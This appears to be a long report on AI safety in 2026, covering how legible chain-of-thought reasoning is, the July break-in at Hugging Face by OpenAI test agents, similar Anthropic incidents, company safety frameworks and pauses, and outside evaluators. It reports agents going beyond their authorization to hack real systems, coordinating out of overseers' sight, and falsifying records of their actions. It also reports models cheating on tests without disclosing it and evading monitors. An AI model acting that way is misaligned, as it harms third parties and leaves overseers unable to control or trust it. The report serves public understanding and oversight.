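OpenAI reports that models' written reasoning is becoming somewhat less revealing. It found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and that Astra could do more without writing any reasoning at all. It also measured how well models could alter their written reasoning when instructed to, because reasoning that a model can alter at will is poor evidence of what it is thinking. For reasoning of medium length, the success rate rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 to 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.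 When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra did even better in some tests.

A falling rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that a model has become better at hiding it. This doubt applies to the replayed coding tasks, because OpenAI judged misalignment there by reading the chain of thought. If Astra writes less that sounds suspicious, it will be flagged less often even if it behaves no better.

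The planted-flag test is much less open to this objection because OpenAI counted attacks rather than thoughts, and attacks leave traces whatever the model writes. OpenAI also argues that a monitor could recognize many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. It found no sign that Astra could conceal elaborate reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to misdeeds that need little written thought. Astra also evaded monitors mostly when told to, which shows ability rather than inclination. These are good replies about gross misconduct, but they don't help with quiet underperformance in safety research, where mediocre work may be the only visible sign.

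AISI looked for cheating in its tests of cyber skills and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and their reasoning often did not mention it. Testers who relied only on the models' reasoning or answers would have missed many of these cases.

Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it doesn't know what did. It says that if later models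 decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, such as reading the activity inside the network directly.

### What developers choose to publish

Companies design many of these tests, run them on their own products and decide which results to publish. A company could run 50 tests and describe only the 20 that went well, and a reader of the system card would not know about the other 30.

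Still, developers have published many unflattering findings about their own models. OpenAI announced at Astra's launch that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and published findings by AISI and Apollo that undercut its claim of better alignment. Anthropic disclosed that its audits had missed serious problems. Test results also led OpenAI to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and describing its work accurately.

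Unfavourable results in a system card are fairly credible because the company had no commercial reason to invent them, while favourable results need outside confirmation. Government testers help because they can publish their own findings, as AISI did with the 29.2% figure. But they too depend on access, and Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days. Anthropic now plans to report on its models' behaviour more often than at each release. The first such report since that promise, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), omits the names of the organizations affected and some details of each case. Anthropic gave sensible reasons, but the omissions make it difficult to check its judgement that the harm was minimal.

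### How failures can multiply while the rate falls

Astra's 2 attacks in 500 runs, under AISI's clearer instructions, are a failure rate of 0.4%. An agent that failed at that rate over a million tasks would fail

0.004 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 times.

Suppose people trusted an older agent with only 100,000 tasks and it failed on 2% of them, or 2,000. The newer agent fails at a fifth of that rate, but it causes twice as many failures because people trust it with ten times as many tasks.

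Two failures are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. By the usual statistical standard, 2 failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, or roughly 500 to 14,000 failures in a million. Even a model that never fails in 1,000 runs could have a true rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million.

AISI built its situation to provoke attacks, so ordinary work should produce far fewer. The replayed coding tasks are a better guide to ordinary work. At their rates, a million tasks would produce about 1,350 serious flags with Sol and 630 with Astra. But OpenAI's researchers used their agents eleven times as much in October as in May. If the number of coding tasks grew in the same proportion, from one million to eleven million, Astra would produce about 6,900 serious flags, more than Sol's 1,350 on the original million despite its lower rate.

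## Incidents in which AI systems acted outside their limits

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a controlled test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, using the flag-hunting exercises in ExploitGym. The filters that block hacking in its products would have hidden what the models could do, so OpenAI switched them off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and to attack only the program in its own exercise.

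Many of the exercises were impossible. Each one told the agent to use a particular weakness in the target program, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of cases that weakness can't produce the flag. OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. These unsolved exercises made up 22% of the total but 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another.

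### What the agents did

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. They all used the same internal store of software packages, and the next day some of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board. By 13 July these agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both safety research groups.

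The agents also found a way through the store to the internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, and posted them on the board. On 11 July the agents used these credentials to break into Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran without the usual safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

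In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running their own code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of its network. They ran code on 41 servers, took passwords and keys, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They also broke into somebody else's application on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and datasets that its users download.

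Most of the attack ended before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think some outside process shut them down, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Why they attacked

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Based on the agents' messages and written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

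OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent that simply submitted its flag would have passed.

The two explanations overlap. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer among their reasons and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' work. When an AI model picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

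In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The transcripts contradict this, if knowing is judged by what the agents wrote in their reasoning. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another noted that the attack was outside its instructions and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent called the activity malicious and refused to join. In their search, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, but none that told one.

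Agents also developed a way to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain small tests of it. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. But people investigating an incident read the same transcripts, so the method could mislead them too.

OpenAI's training had probably encouraged some of this. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The agent still received a reward, because the reward depended on the result and the result looked right, which is an example of the supervision problem. OpenAI also found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as one of the relevant training runs went on.

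The independent investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, although the researchers noted in the report where it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

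### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first known note for other agents, asking for a file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents, but the people on call decided the test could continue.

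On 4 July the agents sent so much traffic to the package store that it crashed. Investigators found the next day that agents had gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI replaced it, fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders of incident response had not understood how much the agents were communicating.

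Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's systems, and the investigation turned up Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. It might have done so later if the agents had not also attacked its own systems.

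Filters on other companies' AI models also slowed down Hugging Face's defenders, while the agents attacking it had none. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the filters couldn't tell a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which had ended in break-ins at three real organizations. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

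The table compares these incidents with OpenAI's. "Delay" means the time from the event to the first public account by the developer.

| Date | Developer and model | Setting | Harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 26 May | OpenAI, agents in training | Training runs | Used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials and created a repository there | Two to three months |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI, research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking test | Broke into Hugging Face | Ten days |
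| 19 July | OpenAI, research models | Hacking tests | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets | About two and a half weeks |
| April to July | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking test | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | Up to four months |
| April to July | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking test | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and broke into a security company | Up to four months |
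| April to July | Anthropic, research model | Hacking test | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Up to four months |

The figure of 956 secrets comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which also reports that Meta's models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places Anthropic's cases between April and July. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards, and cite a UK AI Security Institute incident report on the institute's own cyber tests.

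Most of the delay in Anthropic's cases came before anyone noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them on 24 July, began notifying the organizations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after linking the agents to it, but it was slower to disclose the warning signs. Staff had seen message-board activity in May, but OpenAI first described the board publicly on 5 August, according to a later article by Fortune (2026).

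### How people described the same events

OpenAI first announced the incident on 21 July, under a headline about two companies that "partner to address security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). The headline did not make clear that one company's AI had broken into the other. By late August OpenAI was calling the agents' actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. Its technical report described the incident as the first known unauthorized attack by a group of automated agents, but also as "an outlier scenario".

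Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had not acted maliciously, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Officials were more interested in possible liability than in why the agents acted as they did. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

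One of the independent investigators went much further in a personal article on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and writing that it might be the last one people get.

Anthropic thought its own cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, is much more dramatic, and it is misleading for Anthropic's cases because someone had left Claude unconfined.

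### Failed control or human error?

The evidence for human error is strongest in Anthropic's cases. Claude had instructions to hack, and people had wrongly told it that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. It used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. The research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic could have prevented all three incidents by checking the internet connection.

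Claude Opus 4.7 identified the system it had reached as real in all four of its runs, and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. A correct setup would have prevented the harm without changing how either model handled the evidence.

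The Hugging Face attack is harder to blame on a mistake in the setup. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws, and they continued after writing that they had no permission. OpenAI's repair in early July lasted only a few days. People did make mistakes, such as assigning impossible exercises and letting separate agents share a store. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut this kind of attack to less than 1% of its earlier rate.

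The damage was limited in all the known cases. After finding the problems, both companies made changes and paused some of their work, and OpenAI shut down the research model and rebuilt the affected systems. This is evidence against the most alarming interpretation. People could stop the agents once they noticed them, so none of these incidents was a full loss of control.

The limited damage is weaker evidence that control was adequate, because the agents sought little from Hugging Face beyond information about a test. Nothing OpenAI did between 11 and 13 July would have stopped them from deleting data. One agent described rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines as an ethical risk and decided against it. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was relying on the agent's own restraint without knowing it at the time.

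Human error also doesn't rule out a failure of control. A bank that leaves its vault open by mistake has still left the money unprotected. If models are getting better at finding mistakes, developers will have to make fewer of them to remain as safe as before. On balance, these incidents show that control failed outside the laboratory at more than one company, though in Anthropic's cases the failure would have been easy to prevent.

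### What case reports cannot show

Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the runs in which AI agents stayed within their limits, which are needed to calculate how often agents exceed them. It found that they did so in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. All of these runs were hacking tests, so the rate doesn't show how often agents that book flights or write software exceed their limits. It also excludes any incidents the review missed.

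For the Hugging Face attack, the rate depends on which agents one includes:

- Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, 700 is at most about 3.5%.
- Of the roughly 1,200 that joined the message board, it is about 58%.
- Of the 533 agents that the investigators identified as already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The behaviour looks rare by the first figure and almost universal by the last. None of the figures should be treated as the result of hundreds of independent tests, because the 700 agents read one another's messages and copied one another, which makes their actions closer to a single group incident than to 700 separate ones.

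The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and the earliest had gone unnoticed since April. A company that never reviewed its records could truthfully report that it had found nothing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was therefore right to caution that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's longer list of 44 incidents. That list is better evidence that the problem extends beyond a single company, but it can't show whether misbehaviour is becoming more common, since neither the number of agents in use nor the effort spent looking for incidents has stayed constant.

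METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it for safety. They could read what its agents had written but could not test whether it would do the same thing again.

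## Company safety promises compared with company conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks long before their models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. A safety framework typically lists a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, defines levels for each, and sets out what the company will do, such as adding protections, when a model reaches them.

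AI companies' safety frameworks are hard for outsiders to check because the companies run most of the tests and decide for themselves whether a model has reached a specified level. The same problem would arise if a chemical plant promised its neighbours to stop production whenever the pressure in a tank passed a certain level. The neighbours could read the promise and see whether the plant was running, but only the plant's staff could read the gauge.

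Promises with deadlines are easier to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal for 1 January 2027: to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and records that the company reached the goal on 6 October. Readers can see what Anthropic promised and when, but they have to trust its comparison of the internal method with the bounty programme.

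### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies. Its seven graders were Stuart Russell, the machine-learning researchers David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj, the governance expert Robert Trager, Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organization that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute's staff gave them evidence on 37 indicators in six areas:

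- Risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release.
- Current harms (9), such as scores on public safety benchmarks, responses to incidents, and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4), such as whether the thresholds are measurable.
- Existential safety (4), such as plans for controlling far more capable AI.
- Governance and accountability (4), such as protection for whistleblowers.
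- Information sharing (10), such as incident reporting and positions on safety laws.

The experts graded only the areas they knew and could weight the indicators as they liked. The Institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six results. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. The table also includes scores from the two previous editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, from July and December 2025.

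| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
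| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

Most of the score changes since December are too small to mean much. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the Institute had added two indicators and a reviewer in the meantime. DeepSeek's score almost tripled and then halved within a year, which probably reflects the grading as much as any change at DeepSeek. xAI's decline is more convincing because its score nearly halved, it stopped answering the survey, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

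Existential safety was the worst area. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises the objection that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and chose several graders who share its concerns. Krueger, one of those graders, initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the Institute organized, and another is whether it answered the Institute's survey.

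Those two indicators make up only about 3% of the overall score if the graders weighted all ten in their area equally. The panel's views probably influenced the existential safety grades much more. But when that area is left out and the other five letter grades are averaged, Anthropic rises only to about a B-, and the only change in the order is that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places. Strong views on AI risk may explain why the grades are so low, but they don't explain why Anthropic did so much better than xAI.

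Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a fair complaint about indicators that reward central control, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a full safety framework, which it could do however it releases its models.

The index's dependence on public information is a bigger problem. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure and has to assume companies' official reports are true. A company can also publish good tests without running them safely. OpenAI came first in risk assessment on evidence that ended on 3 June 2026, and about five weeks later agents in one of its own risk assessments broke into Hugging Face.

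### Anthropic's promise to pause

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic's change received the most attention because the company had made the clearest promise.

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 removed this requirement in February 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the most careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral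 commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* gives another reason, that no single company could contain the highest levels of risk.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish both safety roadmaps with goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders can dispute specific claims in such reports, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research.

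Anthropic still makes a weaker promise to delay. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a scenario posted on LessWrong, quotes an appendix that requires Anthropic to delay "as needed" while it has a lead, until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic were two months ahead and found a serious problem, the policy would require it to wait at most two months, even if the problem remained unfixed. The promise therefore gives the least protection when competitors are closest. This is close to the race model of Armstrong et al., in which the size of the leading team's lead limits how much safety work it can do.

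In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its old promises, but insists that it broke them. He argues that people had relied on those promises and will now find it harder to trust any laboratory that offers to slow down if others do. Russell said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's policy contains no such statement, but Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the company to release a potentially unsafe model if a competitor does so first.

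Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had argued for the change, thinks the original mistake was making such specific commitments. Anthropic's review of the policy found mixed results. The policy had led to stronger safeguards and prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, which California and New York then wrote into law. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous any given model was, especially in biology, and governments had acted very slowly.

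The change came the same week Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept unrestricted military use of Claude. His demand concerned the military's use of existing models, not the training of new ones, so the timing alone is weak evidence that he caused the change.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

In October 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a team called Preparedness to study catastrophic risks from its models, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The company's Preparedness Framework at first ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* (roughly, "OpenAI removes manipulation and disinformation from its list of critical risks") summarizes an April 2025 revision, under which OpenAI would consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable protections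 and might release a "critical" one if a competitor had already released something similar. The revision made part of OpenAI's promise depend on its rivals' conduct, ten months before Anthropic did the same.

The top level was hypothetical until 7 August 2026, when OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest security for all work with Astra and kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met the new standard, giving priority to safety research. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Before the Hugging Face break-in, its monitoring had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools.

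In the new monitoring, detectors read the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The main part of the Hugging Face attack lasted almost 13 hours, so a system that met these targets might have stopped most of it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors.

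On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level, the highest in its framework, and two days later it began releasing the model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. The Critical rating therefore changed who could use Astra and for what, but didn't keep it off the market. Releasing it may have been reasonable if the safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

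The company had also said in August that it would revise the framework. It had a good reason, since the July attack happened during a test and the framework needed to cover training as well as release. But the revision came when the framework first applied to one of the company's products, so the company should expect people to compare the two versions closely.

### The Preparedness team

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the story. OpenAI replied the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

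The two accounts are closer than they sound. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes the arrangement itself, in which senior staff in existing teams each look after one kind of risk. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. That could matter if, for example, a model's hacking skills helped it interfere with the research meant to check its ability to improve itself. OpenAI can reply that Jain sees them all, but outsiders can't tell how well this works in practice.

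ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists recent departures, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar. The departures make the reorganization look worse, but they don't show that OpenAI was doing less safety work. The hours its staff recorded on safety and alignment were rising during those months.

### Pauses, delays and withheld releases

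The leading companies did slow some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Company | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Some other research, under stricter controls | After two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Restarted on 28 August |
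| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Tests of its defences | Resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Releases of models it had already trained | Due to end in January, but Anthropic may extend it |
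| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days after training | Other uses, including safety research | An experiment with no stated end |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

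OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI had spent much of the summer strengthening the same kind of defences, but had missed these serious weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. OpenAI says it fixed the problems and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

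Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more than either training pause, because it had already built the model. But GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later, and it still had some of the trouble with accurate reporting that was part of the reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1.

### Was Anthropic's delay a real sacrifice?

Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was still unsatisfactory in January. He called a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, the company makes roughly as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve.

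A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. In that case, the announcement would describe a normal gap in the schedule. Another reader thought that a lie this public would tempt someone at the company to expose it. That makes outright deception less likely, but a real delay could still slow the company less than it seems. Anthropic could settle much of this by letting an outside evaluator confirm when the next run had been ready to start and how the company used its computers instead.

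The same discussion explains why Anthropic asks everyone to slow down but won't stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. By their estimates, stopping alone would make a disaster more likely, even though they consider a 20% risk dreadful. This reasoning depends on the company's opinion of its own carefulness, and every competitor can reason the same way.

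Anthropic's shares rose despite the delay, closing 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News. The Bulgarian report gave the rise as 5%. Other news also affected the price.

The 14-day wait begins after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz reports, and applies only to research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic decides which models meet that description. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic could therefore begin training its next model in the same month.

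Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models during these weeks. A company can release finished models while it delays new training, as Anthropic did, so the releases don't show that Google was careless. They don't break a promise either. The head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' calls for one all depend on others stopping too. If two companies slow down alone, the third gets ahead, as Anthropic predicted when it dropped its pledge.

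### How independent are embedded evaluators?

Evaluators who work inside an AI company could see safety information that outsiders can't. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. This goes well beyond reading a system card, because someone who can talk to engineers every week may learn that a test was badly designed or that the company overrode a warning to meet a deadline.

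OpenAI has also tried outside scrutiny. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A company's framework would not reveal this kind of fault. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it relied on in practice, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

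Evaluators may find more than they can publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's study of the company's acceleration, and one sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much". A government agency could read the full version of such a report in confidence, so that at least one reader without a commercial interest would know what the public version left out.

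METR's disclosures about its independence are fairly detailed. It disclosed its staff's social ties to the companies and the job offer to one co-author, and said that none of its employees owned shares in Anthropic at the time of the study. A METR employee told Mother Jones that the organization considered it extremely important to minimize such pressures.

METR refuses company money and has a stricter rule on job offers, but it still needs the companies to invite it back. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter a bank even if its managers disliked their last report. METR has no such right at Anthropic or OpenAI. It has nonetheless published findings unwelcome to both companies, including its judgement that Anthropic's risk report understated how fast the company was accelerating. Outsiders can't know whether METR's dependence on the companies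 has led it to soften any of its findings.

A legal right of access would also help with simpler problems. METR and Redwood need OpenAI's permission to test whether its agents can still hide from the monitors.

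## How the public responds to promotion and to warnings

Giving outside evaluators the right to enter AI companies would require a law, and politicians are more likely to pass one if voters want it. Researchers can study news coverage to learn what voters hear about AI and use polls to learn what they think, but they need experiments to learn whether a message changed anyone's mind.

### What people hear

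In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. The topics included job replacement, bias and existential risk. They also conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals about these topics in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

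People repeatedly disagreed about whether AI should follow rules that experts write or learn from data, whether it is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow it down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed the moral side of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, but not both. One said that words like "catastrophic" made them "switch off completely".

Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can turn into promotion as people repeat it. Suppose someone says that superintelligence is coming and that governments should therefore regulate AI strictly. If people repeat only the prediction, investors hear a reason to invest. The best-known example is Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The idea is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how often this happens.

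The balance between promotion and caution in news stories also varies with the sources reporters use. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI in three leading American newspapers from July 2021 to June 2022. Articles were more positive when only an AI tool's developers or sellers discussed it. Overall, the coverage was cautious and dealt more with everyday uses than with grand predictions. The sources may not have caused the difference in tone, since a reporter writing a short piece about a new product may call only the company that makes it.

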